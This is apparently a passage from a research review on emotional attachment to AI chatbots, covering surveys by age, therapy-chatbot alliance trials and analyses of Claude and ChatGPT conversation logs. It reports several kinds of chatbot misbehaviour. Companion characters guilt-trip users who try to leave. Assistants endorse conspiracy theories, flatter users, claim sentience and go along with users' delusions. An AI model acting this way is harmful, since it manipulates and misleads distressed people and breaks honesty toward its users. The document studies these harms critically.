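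So a few sentences of description can make a chatbot seem somewhat more companionable to strangers. Finding a chatbot companionable is not the same as being attached to it, though, and only two of the participants regularly used an AI companion. Banks and Li also found little sign that loneliness changed the link between believing in an AI's mind and seeing it as a companion, but a sample of 46 people is too small to rule out such an effect.

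*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a longer experiment, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions raised users' sense of being understood by about 10 percentage points and their separation distress by about 6. Users' willingness to rely on the AI and to share personal information rose by 2 to 3 points.

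Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking model and weaker when the model was more relationship-seeking, perhaps because an overeager chatbot puts people off as an overeager acquaintance does. The experiment shows that attachment depends partly on the product, but not whether anxious people react more strongly than others. A survey that finds anxious people more attached to AI may therefore partly reflect which products they choose.

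People who had emotional conversations with the AI relied on it more than people who talked about politics, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The gap in willingness to share personal information more than doubled. This seems to conflict with the 28-day ChatGPT trial, in which people assigned personal topics became less dependent than those who could discuss anything. One reason may be that the newer study's measure of reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions. People who were already discussing their problems with it would naturally score higher on that measure than people discussing politics.

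### Who turns to AI for mental health support

Many people now take their problems to general-purpose AI assistants that were not designed for therapy. The figures at the start come from *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a survey by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues (2026). Of the 584 generative AI users surveyed, 29.3% had sought support from it, rising to 47.0% among those in severe distress.

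The participants came from an Israeli online panel and were between 18 and 70, according to the AI PSYCH Portal, a website where researchers compare surveys of this kind. The portal compares them with 499 American adults who had used language models and had an ongoing mental health condition, 48.7% of whom had used AI for support. This is close to the Israeli figure, although the Americans qualified by having an ongoing condition and the Israelis by having had a very difficult week. Both surveys covered only people who already used AI, so the share of all distressed people who turn to it must be lower.

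Distress was the main predictor of seeking support. Attachment anxiety also predicted it at first, but the link largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for distress. They suggest that anxiously attached people turn to AI mainly because they are in greater emotional need. If so, the trait still matters, because it makes people distressed more often and distress leads them to use the chatbot. But distress could also have raised people's scores for attachment anxiety, as it would have with Denise. Adjusting for distress would remove the link under either explanation.

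The result also affects how to interpret the University of Washington study, which did not adjust for distress. Some of the emotional engagement that Wang and colleagues attribute to anxious attachment may instead be due to distress the young people felt when they filled in the survey.

More avoidant people, by contrast, were less likely to seek support from AI at a given level of distress. In the survey by Ciriello and colleagues, lonelier avoidant users felt more intimacy with their AI companions, but those users had already chosen a companion. Avoidant people in general may find it hard to ask for help at all.

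*The Relational Amplifier* (2026), which appears to analyse the same survey, used an attachment questionnaire reworded to measure how insecure people felt towards AI. Seeing AI as more humanlike went with less insecurity among people with little distress, but with more insecurity among highly distressed people. The people most likely to have sought support combined high distress, high anthropomorphism and high insecurity towards AI.

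The researchers conclude that distressed people project their insecurities onto a humanlike machine. If so, making a support chatbot more human could unsettle the people who need it most. But distressed users may also have good reasons to feel insecure. Someone who depends on a chatbot at night has more to lose if it forgets an earlier conversation or becomes unavailable. The finding about support-seeking also rests on few people, because only 171 participants had sought support and far fewer could have scored high on all three measures.

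### Alliance in therapy chatbots

Some chatbots are designed to treat people, and researchers often ask their users about the working alliance. Many researchers now use a short version of the Working Alliance Inventory that covers goals and tasks as well as the bond.

*Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* compares scores for its agent, Pat, with published scores for other chatbots and human therapists. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports a score from a trial by Heinz and colleagues. In *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025) measured the alliance with Clare, a voice agent that combines language models with rules written by psychologists.

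| Helper | Average alliance score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Woebot | 3.36 |
| Chatbot in the trial by Heinz and colleagues | about 3.6 |
| Wysa | 3.75 |
| Clare | 3.76 |
| Human therapists, in one published comparison | about 3.8 |
| Pat | 4.04 to 4.10 |

On these figures, people feel about as strong an alliance with a chatbot as with a therapist. The comparison is rough because the users had different problems and only those who stayed long enough to answer were counted. People may also expect less of software and rate it more generously.

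Schäfer and colleagues measured users' alliance with Clare three to five days after sign-up, and participants needed to have completed only one introductory call of about three to six minutes. That is little time to reach more than superficial agreement on the goals of treatment. The high score probably partly reflects first impressions and relief at having found help without having to face anyone. About a third of Clare's users gave avoiding embarrassment as a reason for trying it.

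It is harder to say whether people who start out more unwell form a stronger alliance, because most studies in the review did not measure alliance directly. Clare users with more severe symptoms and more loneliness tended to report a stronger alliance. The depressed hospital patients in Boston also had higher bond scores, although there were only 19 of them. Both results come from the first days of contact, and the Clare paper lists the company that makes Clare among its affiliations.

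Trials can also miss the link because of whom they exclude. *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI therapies for social anxiety disorder and excluded people with severe depression or a substantial risk of suicide. This was sensible because the trial did not monitor suicide risk during treatment. But it also narrowed the range of severity, which makes any link between severity and alliance harder to detect, and it means the trial can't show how the most unwell people would bond with an AI therapist.

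More severe symptoms seem to predict greater improvement. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a two-week pilot, people who started with worse symptoms improved much more than others. Some of this improvement would happen without a chatbot, because people often sign up at a low point and then recover somewhat. Greater improvement also doesn't mean a stronger bond with the chatbot.

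### When a bond is part of the help

Clients who report a stronger alliance with a human therapist tend to do better. If the same is true of chatbots, removing all warmth from them to prevent attachment might also remove some of the benefit.

The largest trial here gives this idea some support. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with an AI platform, in-person group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the AI group improved by about 2.2 points more than either other group. It also improved more than the waiting list on depression, but not on post-traumatic stress. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI used it more (β = 0.31) and improved more (β = −0.58, where a negative value means fewer symptoms).

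The comparison with group therapy is less impressive than it sounds, because the therapy groups did no better than the waiting list on anxiety. The link between alliance and improvement is open to the same objection as the chain from anxiety to problematic use. Shoshani and colleagues randomly assigned the treatment but not the alliance, so students who were getting better anyway may have credited the AI and felt warmly towards it.

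A trial of AI therapy for social anxiety shows that people can form an alliance with an AI before there is clear evidence that it helps them. Hlynsson and colleagues assigned 102 Swedish adults to cognitive behavioural therapy, psychodynamic therapy or a waiting list. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet delivered both therapies. The alliance formed early and held steady in both therapy groups. After four weeks, however, neither group had improved significantly more than the waiting-list group, which had also improved. A month later, the psychodynamic group was ahead of the waiting-list group, but the cognitive behavioural group was not reliably ahead. With about 34 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

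The best test would give people the same therapy from a warmer and a cooler version of the same agent. The steering experiment shows that researchers can now vary warmth within one model. Stronger bonds would be worth the risk of attachment if the warmer version also improved recovery, but there would be little reason to take that risk if it didn't.

A strong bond is also easier to justify when it helps someone do a difficult exercise than when it mainly brings them back to the app. Clare's users, for instance, are supposed to practise sleep routines and ways of postponing worry, which they can continue without the chatbot. A companion chatbot can offer the same warmth without giving users anything to do beyond talking to it. A strong bond can be dangerous if the chatbot goes along with a false and frightening belief, as chatbots have done with users' delusions.

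Therapy trials provide little evidence of how often such bonds do harm. In the review of therapy chatbots, no study attributed serious harm directly to a chatbot, but many did not report adverse events at all. In the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 11% of users described negative experiences, including feeling misunderstood, receiving wrong information and being flattered. More frequent users tended to report a stronger alliance (ρ = 0.26, a rank correlation). The alliance may have helped them persist, or they may have been coming to depend on it, and the questionnaire results are consistent with either explanation.

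A bond can also make an ordinary safety measure more painful. If Clare detects suicidal thoughts or severe distress, it refers the user to a crisis line and blocks further use. There is a good case for the referral, because a crisis line can offer a human response that Clare cannot. But a user who relies on Clare would lose access to it when they most need support, which might be especially hard for someone who fears abandonment.

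## Age: teenagers and older adults

Age is easier to record than distress or a fear of rejection, but harder to interpret. A 16-year-old and a 70-year-old differ in maturity, memory, how much they use chatbots, how lonely they are, whom they can ask for help and the decades they grew up in. A single survey can't separate the effect of being 16 from the effect of being born around 2010, because all its 16-year-olds were born at about the same time. If teenagers like chatbots because they are adolescents, they should grow out of it, but if it's because they grew up with chatbots, they may still be confiding in them at 40.

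### Counting the young people who turn to AI for comfort

Estimates of how many young people use AI for comfort range from about one in eight to almost two in three. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest estimate, from a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports the highest, from a survey of about 5,500 pupils by the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity. The foundation recruited pupils through schools already enrolled with it, so they may not be typical of pupils nationwide.

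RAND's survey *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covers mental health advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports answers that an advocacy group for children's online safety collected from 1,204 American children in March 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries.

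| Survey | Ages | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| RAND | 12–21 | Asking a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |
| Gallup, described by Gault | 15–22 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
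| Jed Foundation, reported by OPB | 9–17 | Using a chatbot for schoolwork and also for company or when distressed | Nearly two-thirds |

(Common Sense Media gives its figure as 37% of children who use AI, which is about 32% of all children.)

Differences in how the questions were worded probably explain much of the spread in the survey results. A 15-year-old in Texas said he was so scared of a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would count in RAND's survey, which asked about help when nervous, but he might not tell Pew that a chatbot had given him emotional support.

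The higher figures don't imply strong bonds either. In most of Gallup's countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, but only 33% used one for social interaction or relationships, and 46% saw companions mainly as tools or programs. Still, De Freitas reports that about a third had at some point chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation.

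Pew asked adults and teenagers about emotional support in nearly the same words. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share at 20% for ages 18 to 29 and 13% for ages 30 to 49, so the 12% of teenagers is no higher than the share of people in their thirties and forties. Part of the gap between teenagers and young adults may reflect timing, because Pew surveyed the adults more than four months later and use is rising fast (RAND's figure was only 13.1% a year earlier). But the age difference also appears within a single survey. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), the paper behind RAND's figures, reports that the odds of use were about 3.7 times as high in one older group as among 12- to 14-year-olds.

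### Younger teenagers trust more, older ones rely more

Trust seems to move in the opposite direction. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* states that younger teenagers trust companions significantly more than older ones do, though half of all the teenagers distrusted the advice. In the 2026 survey, reliance on AI rose with age:

| | 9–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
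| Use AI every day | 17% | 28% | 30% |
| Would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork | 14% | 25% | 38% |
| Would ask a chatbot first about their health or body | 9% | 11% | 19% |
| Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI* | 29% | 39% | 48% |
| Show at least one sign of dependency* | 25% | 28% | 36% |

*Among children who use AI.

The contrast is plausible but rough, because the two surveys covered different products. Older teenagers have harder homework and more private worries, and 94% of the 16- and 17-year-olds who use AI use it on their own device, compared with 64% of those aged 9 to 12. They have also had more chances to catch a chatbot making things up.

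Common Sense Media calls the difference in trust an AI literacy gap, which is a guess about the cause. In its 2026 survey, 42% of children believed that AI can tell true from false, and 35% rejected the idea. Among those who said they knew a lot about AI, the share rejecting it was hardly higher, at 37%. Treating that belief as wrong is a little crude, because current models can often make the distinction, though not reliably.

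The rise in dependency with age partly reflects heavier use. Among daily users 52% showed at least one sign of dependency, compared with 25% of weekly users, 19% of monthly users and 10% of those who used AI less often. If frequency of use were all that mattered, the expected share for 16- and 17-year-olds would be

(30 × 52% + 31 × 25% + 21 × 19% + 10 × 10%) / 92 = 31%

where 30, 31, 21 and 10 are the percentages of the age group who use AI daily, weekly, monthly and less often, and 92 is their total. The same sum for ages 9 to 12 gives 26%. Frequency of use would therefore account for about 5 of the 11 points between the youngest and oldest groups. With groups of a few hundred, chance could easily account for the other 6. The signs of dependency are also mostly not emotional. One is trouble doing homework without AI, another is finding it hard to give AI up for a month, and only the third,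 feeling that AI understands them better than most people do, suggests a bond.

Loneliness explains less of the age pattern. Among children who used AI, 45% of those who were lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 31% of the others. Even if every 16-year-old were lonely and no 10-year-old were, this 14-point difference would not account for the full 19-point difference between the age groups.

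But loneliness matters more than age in whether a child prefers AI to people. Only 5% of children would take their feelings to a chatbot first, but this rose to 14% among those who often felt lonely and fell to 3% among those who hardly ever felt lonely. Of the children who found it hard to make friends, 22% sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people, compared with 8% of those who found it easy. Lonely children of any age may turn to AI because they have fewer people to ask, whereas older teenagers may simply have more questions.

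A separate survey of more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24, by the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, supports this. It found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and 65% of those users said they had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who didn't know professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have used AI this way. These motives are self-reported, but they suggest a lack of trusted support, which parents and schools could change, unlike a child's age.

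Among teenagers, as among adults, distress is linked to chatbot use. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* reports that the 21% of pupils who had asked a chatbot about feelings or relationships were more likely to feel isolated and to have serious emotional problems. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data suggest that unhappy children seek out AI and that using it may make them unhappier.

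### Trust among pupils in Shanghai

If vulnerability made teenagers trust chatbots, those who are anxious, fragile or ill-informed should trust them most. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 152 chatbot users at three secondary schools in Shanghai, with an average age of just under 16. The pupils rated 12 statements about a chatbot's competence, good intentions, dependability and risks, and answered questionnaires on four traits.

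| Trait | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Resilience (coping with stress and setbacks) | 0.18 |
| A settled sense of identity | 0.13 (could be chance) |
| AI literacy, as rated by the pupils | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Social anxiety | −0.04 (could be chance) |

The more resilient pupils trusted chatbots slightly more, the opposite of what the vulnerability account predicts. Social anxiety was not linked to trust overall, but the pattern differed by age. Among pupils aged about 17, the more anxious ones trusted chatbots less. Among those aged about 14 and a half, the more anxious ones if anything trusted them more, though this could be chance.

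Qiu and colleagues report that the negative link becomes statistically significant at age 16.52, and suggest that pressure from China's university entrance examination may be involved. The slopes and margins of error in their paper imply an age slightly above 17. Either figure marks where the data become conclusive, which depends on the number of pupils studied, so it does not show that anxious teenagers turn against chatbots at that age.

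The resilience result is also uncertain. With 152 pupils, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.33, and the one for AI literacy anywhere from −0.06 to 0.26, so the study can't show that resilience matters more than literacy. Sex made a bigger difference than any of the four traits, with boys averaging 39.1 and girls 34.5 on a scale from 12 to 60 (d ≈ 0.64). If boys also rated themselves as more resilient, some of the resilience result would come from the difference between boys and girls.

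Interviews with 15 of the pupils help explain the weak correlations. These pupils used chatbots mostly for schoolwork, and one said that if she had chosen answer B and the chatbot said D, she would "definitely believe it". All but one had received bad answers, such as invented references, but many blamed their own prompts and tried again. Most said they understood AI fairly well but couldn't explain how it worked, so their literacy scores may measure confidence. The researchers describe the pupils' trust as relatively high, although the average of 36.2 is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale.

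Trust of this kind has little to do with needing a friend. A resilient pupil may trust a chatbot more because she uses it purposefully and gets good results, while an anxious pupil who doubts its answers could still become attached to a companion character she talks to at night. The Shanghai results therefore give reason to doubt that fragile teenagers are generally credulous about AI, but they don't contradict the American finding that children who struggle to make friends more often feel understood by AI.

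### What adolescence itself might add

The usual developmental argument is that teenagers become very sensitive to social approval before they can fully control their impulses. De Freitas applies this argument to companion chatbots that act hurt when a user tries to leave. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used such tactics, including guilt (one character said it existed solely for the user) and role-played restraint (another grabbed the user's wrist). De Freitas argues that these lines make users feel responsible for the character, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone in need as well as giving up a source of comfort. He suggests that adolescents may find this particularly hard to resist.

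The tactics kept people talking for longer, but this was in a general-population sample. To show that adolescents are more susceptible, researchers would have to run the same test on teenagers and adults and compare the effects. The survey figures give the argument only mixed support. Impulse control improves through the teenage years, so if weak impulse control were the main problem, signs of dependency should be most common among the youngest users, but they are most common among the oldest. However, the homework question may hide a real effect, since a 10-year-old has less homework to struggle with.

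Qiu and colleagues expected pupils with a firmer sense of identity to trust chatbots more, because they thought judging a new kind of partner uses the same abilities as forming commitments. The correlation was in the expected direction but too weak to distinguish from chance.

Common Sense Media worries instead about children's skills. Children who found it hard to concentrate on schoolwork were more likely to use AI for it every week (56%, compared with 45% of other children). If AI does the work that would have taught them to concentrate, they may need it more each year. This could happen to adults too, but they have usually learned to write an essay by then. A single survey can't show whether this is happening, and children who struggle have a reason to look for help anyway.

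Differences between countries also make it unlikely that adolescence alone explains young people's attachment to AI. Almost half of the young Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, even though both groups are at the same stage of life. Some of the gap may come from differences in how people in each country answer surveys.

### Few older users, but some keen ones

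Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Older people used chatbots less for everything, but the gap was much wider for some purposes than for others. Fewer older people use chatbots at all, so the last two rows below roughly adjust for this by comparing each use with searching for information, the most common use.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
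| Search for information | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| Get medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Get emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Medical advice, per 100 who search | 50 | 47 | 46 | 55 |
| Emotional support, per 100 who search | 37 | 25 | 11 | 10 |

Of the last two rows, the medical one is roughly flat, so older people who use chatbots seem to ask them for medical advice about as readily as young adults do. Since older people tend to take more medicines, a wrong answer may do them more harm. The emotional row falls steeply with age, which suggests that older users are much less likely to look for comfort from chatbots. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the only reason older people avoid chatbots, because then both rows would be roughly flat.

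Yet the few older adults who do choose a companion may become very fond of it. In the survey by Ciriello and colleagues, older users reported more intimacy with their companions, even when they weren't especially lonely. Age may strengthen these bonds, for instance because older people have more time to talk or have lost more of the people close to them. But the same result could arise even if age had no effect on how easily people bond.

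A survey of current chatbot users could find stronger bonds among older people even if a typical 70-year-old bonds no more readily than a typical 25-year-old. Suppose the inclination to bond follows the same bell curve at every age, but older people face more obstacles to starting, such as installing an app or telling family what it is for. If only the most inclined 7% of young adults and the most inclined 1% of people over 65 become users, the average older user will be about 0.75 standard deviations more inclined to bond than the average younger one.

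Giving people an agent instead of waiting for them to seek one out reduces this problem. The older adults who took home the exercise coach in the walking trial rated their bond with it about as highly as adult hospital patients rated theirs with the virtual nurse. Older people can apparently bond fairly strongly with an agent they didn't seek out, but there is no sign here that they bond more strongly than other adults. A modern companion that can discuss a user's dead husband might produce quite different results from a scripted exercise coach.

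Companion devices that a relative or care service sets up could also reach isolated people who would never install an app, which could help or harm them. De Freitas thinks older users may be particularly vulnerable to characters that seem to need care, because many have lost the family members or pets they used to look after. This is a reasonable extrapolation from what psychologists know about caring for people and animals, but it still needs a test of whether bereaved users find it harder to end a conversation than other people of the same age.

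### Memory and noticing mistakes

Calibrated trust in a chatbot depends on noticing and remembering its mistakes. Ageing tends to slow recall, but it usually leaves knowledge built up over decades intact. A retired pharmacist of 75 may spot a wrong dose that a 25-year-old would accept. Age is therefore a poor guide to who will miss an error.

Dementia raises a separate concern. A person who forgets that yesterday's answer was wrong has no reason to be warier today, and someone who forgets that they are talking to a machine may take its promises literally. This concern justifies caution now, but it is inferred from how memory works, and researchers still need to observe people with memory problems using a chatbot. They could plant errors in the chatbot's answers and compare people who have different memory scores but similar experience with chatbots. Comparing only old and young people would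 not separate the effects of memory from those of experience, much as the hospital trial did not separate the effects of literacy from those of age and familiarity with computers.

### Which claims rest on behaviour

The best behavioural evidence on age comes from the exercise coach, whose software recorded how often older people used it. The figures for companion use, emotional support and dependency are all self-reported. Self-reports are reasonably good at showing whether someone has ever asked a chatbot for comfort, but less reliable for dependence, which people may not recognise or want to admit. Pew and Common Sense Media also recruited the children through their parents, and a 13-year-old may not want to describe a chatbot romance in a survey that a parent agreed to.

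The difference in trust between younger and older teenagers is self-reported, so only a test with planted errors could show whether younger teenagers accept more bad advice. Three other claims are based on analogy with other relationships and other failures of memory: that adolescents are less able to leave a needy chatbot character, that bereaved older people will care for such a character as they cared for a pet, and that dementia prevents people from learning to distrust a chatbot.

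## Vulnerable and attached users in real conversations

Chat logs can reveal signs of dependence that users don't report in surveys. Anthropic and OpenAI, which hold the logs of two of the most widely used assistants, have published figures on how often users seem vulnerable, attached or dependent.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the more detailed figures, drawn from about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, during one week of December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, wanted to know how often an assistant might undermine a person's own judgement, which they call disempowerment.

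### Three distortions and four risk factors

Suppose Denise, the invented letting agent, asks an assistant about a new boyfriend who takes a day to answer her messages. If it tells her that he is certainly seeing someone else, it may distort her beliefs. If it tells her that self-respect matters more than a second chance, even though she cares more about forgiveness, it may distort her value judgement. If it writes a break-up message that she sends unchanged, even though she had wanted to talk to him, it distorts her action.

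A transcript rarely shows whether the boyfriend is faithful or what Denise values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected would be mild, and confirming a delusion would be severe. They counted a distortion as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user's regret over a message the assistant had drafted.

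They also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't harmful distortions themselves but might make one more likely. The rates in the last column come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Factor | What it means | Example of a severe case | Conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Distress, crisis or isolation that weakens a person's judgement | A user in immediate danger | 1 in 300 |
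| Attachment | A strong bond with the assistant as a friend or partner | "I don't know who I am without you" | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | Trouble functioning without the assistant | "I can't get through my day without you" | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | Placing the assistant's judgement above one's own | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

"Reliance" here is closer to dependence than to following advice. Under the rating rules, someone who consults Claude all day but copes well without it gets a reliance rating of "none".

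### How a model rated the conversations

Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they used language models at each stage. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as routine coding help, and those where the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation for the three distortions and four factors, following long written instructions. If it rated the potential for a distortion as moderate or higher, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. It then wrote short descriptions of the behaviour it found. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster without identifying anyone.

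To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, giving 350 ratings to compare. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for everything except "severe". The 74% is reasonable for such a subjective task, but because only one person did the labelling, it is unknown whether others would have agreed with the labels. In a separate check, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

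### How common the risks are

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts the rate at about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild potential was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type of distortion.

The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion (a chart in Anthropic's summary puts it at about 9.5%). The figure was about 5% for health care and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly talks to Claude about their partner.

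Between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with the potential for distortion became more common among those that users rated. These conversations also received above-average approval. The cause of the increase is unclear. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings.

Even small percentages can amount to many conversations. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found for Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The same calculation gives roughly 83,000 conversations with severe attachment and 40,000 with severe reliance.

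These are numbers of conversations, and the number of people could be very different. If the same severely vulnerable users each had ten such conversations every day, the 300,000 daily conversations would come from only 30,000 people. If each user had one such conversation a week, the weekly total would be 2.1 million people. The published rate is compatible with both. The calculation also assumes that the other chatbot's users resemble Claude's, many of whom come for help with code. A companion chatbot would probably have higher rates.

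### Who the attached and reliant users are

In the cluster summaries, most people in conversations with moderate or severe reliance seemed to have some human support, but with gaps. About a quarter seemed to have no working support, and a smaller share had strong support. This fits the earlier survey of companion chatbot users, in which some people depended on a chatbot despite having satisfying social lives.

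Attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and romantic partnerships were also common. Most were attached to the assistant itself, and a minority to a character they had created.

Another cluster contained people who kept asking the same question, often about their health or a relationship, and couldn't stop after promising "just one more question". Someone with high attachment anxiety might well do this, but health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder can produce the same behaviour, and the logs contain no questionnaire responses that would distinguish them.

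### Whether vulnerable users are at greater risk

The more vulnerable or reliant a user was, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, attachment and authority projection were most strongly linked to signs of actual distortion.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations. Some users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending a partner or relative messages written by Claude, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because people who still hold a false belief don't report it as a mistake, and people who regret a message may never mention it to Claude.

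The ratings of the user and of the distortion both came from the same transcript, and the instructions for the two overlap, so a link between them may not mean that vulnerable and attached people are easier to mislead. For example, severe reliance includes a user asking whether to get out of bed and what to eat, and severe distortion of actions includes being unable to decide on basic activities without the AI. A conversation that meets one description will often meet the other.

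The instructions also tell the model to rate a distortion as more severe when the stakes are high, and they list mental health crises as high stakes. If Claude gave the same bad answer to a calm user and to a user in crisis, the second conversation could get a higher rating for distortion. This would link vulnerability to distortion even if both users ignored the answer.

Conversation length could create a similar link, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to detect both attachment and distortion. Attached users may also be more likely to come back and tell Claude how things went. If Denise sends the break-up message and closes the window, the log contains no sign of harm. A user who thinks of Claude as a close friend may return an hour later in tears, and that conversation is then counted as harmful.

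The result for authority projection is especially doubtful. Only 539 conversations had a moderate or severe rating, and some of them involved users who made Claude call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the scale should measure. Severe ratings were about twice as common as moderate ones, which was not true of any other scale. The ratings may reflect words such as "Master" more than real deference.

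Using one Claude model to rate conversations with other Claude models creates a different problem. If the models share a blind spot, such as mistaking flattery for support, the rater will miss some distortions, and the published rates will be too low. This would make vulnerable users look more at risk only if the blind spot varied with the kind of user. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions, so another company could repeat the ratings on its own logs with a different model.

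Some of the link with vulnerability is probably real, if only because people in crisis tend to talk about the personal matters where the risk is highest. To find out how much, researchers could have one rater judge how vulnerable the user is from the opening messages and another judge Claude's replies without seeing the first rating. They would also need to follow the same people across many conversations to see whose beliefs and decisions changed.

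### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for users as well as for messages. The last column below multiplies the weekly user rates by 800 million, about the number of weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
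| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%* | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

*Also includes suicidal thoughts and less explicit signs.

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would overstate the total.

OpenAI's rate is higher for users than for messages because a user counts for the whole week after one worrying exchange, even if all their other messages are about recipes. Claude's rate of severe attachment, about 0.08% of conversations, falls between the two, as one would expect, since a conversation contains several messages and a user may have several conversations. But the companies define attachment differently, so we can't tell from these rates which assistant has more attached users.

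OpenAI also warns that detecting rare signs means accepting some false alarms. Suppose that 300 in every million users show real signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 2,500 of the other users, it will flag about 700 people per million. That matches the published 0.07%, but more than half of the flags would be wrong. The severe ratings for Claude could have the same problem, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to measure such a low error rate.

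A method that rates each message or conversation separately may also miss someone who is slowly getting worse. In a later post on recognising risk from context, OpenAI notes that warning signs can be spread across messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new rates. At the October rates, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of heightened attachment. Those rates may no longer apply, because OpenAI had changed how its models respond to such users and expected its measurement methods to change.

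Neither company's rates show how many of these people would have been unwell anyway. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have psychosis or suicidal thoughts in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist. To show that ChatGPT makes people worse, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or who use it differently.

### What one person's log can't settle

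Complete conversations offer far more detail than rates, but cover far fewer people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had reported it. Many of these users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Most of the chats were with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, so current models may behave differently.

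All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person and expressed friendship or love for it. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or implied that it was sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. These patterns suggest that a bond with the chatbot and false beliefs about it can develop together. But the study had no comparison group of people who loved a chatbot and came to no harm, so it can't show that such a bond makes delusions more likely.

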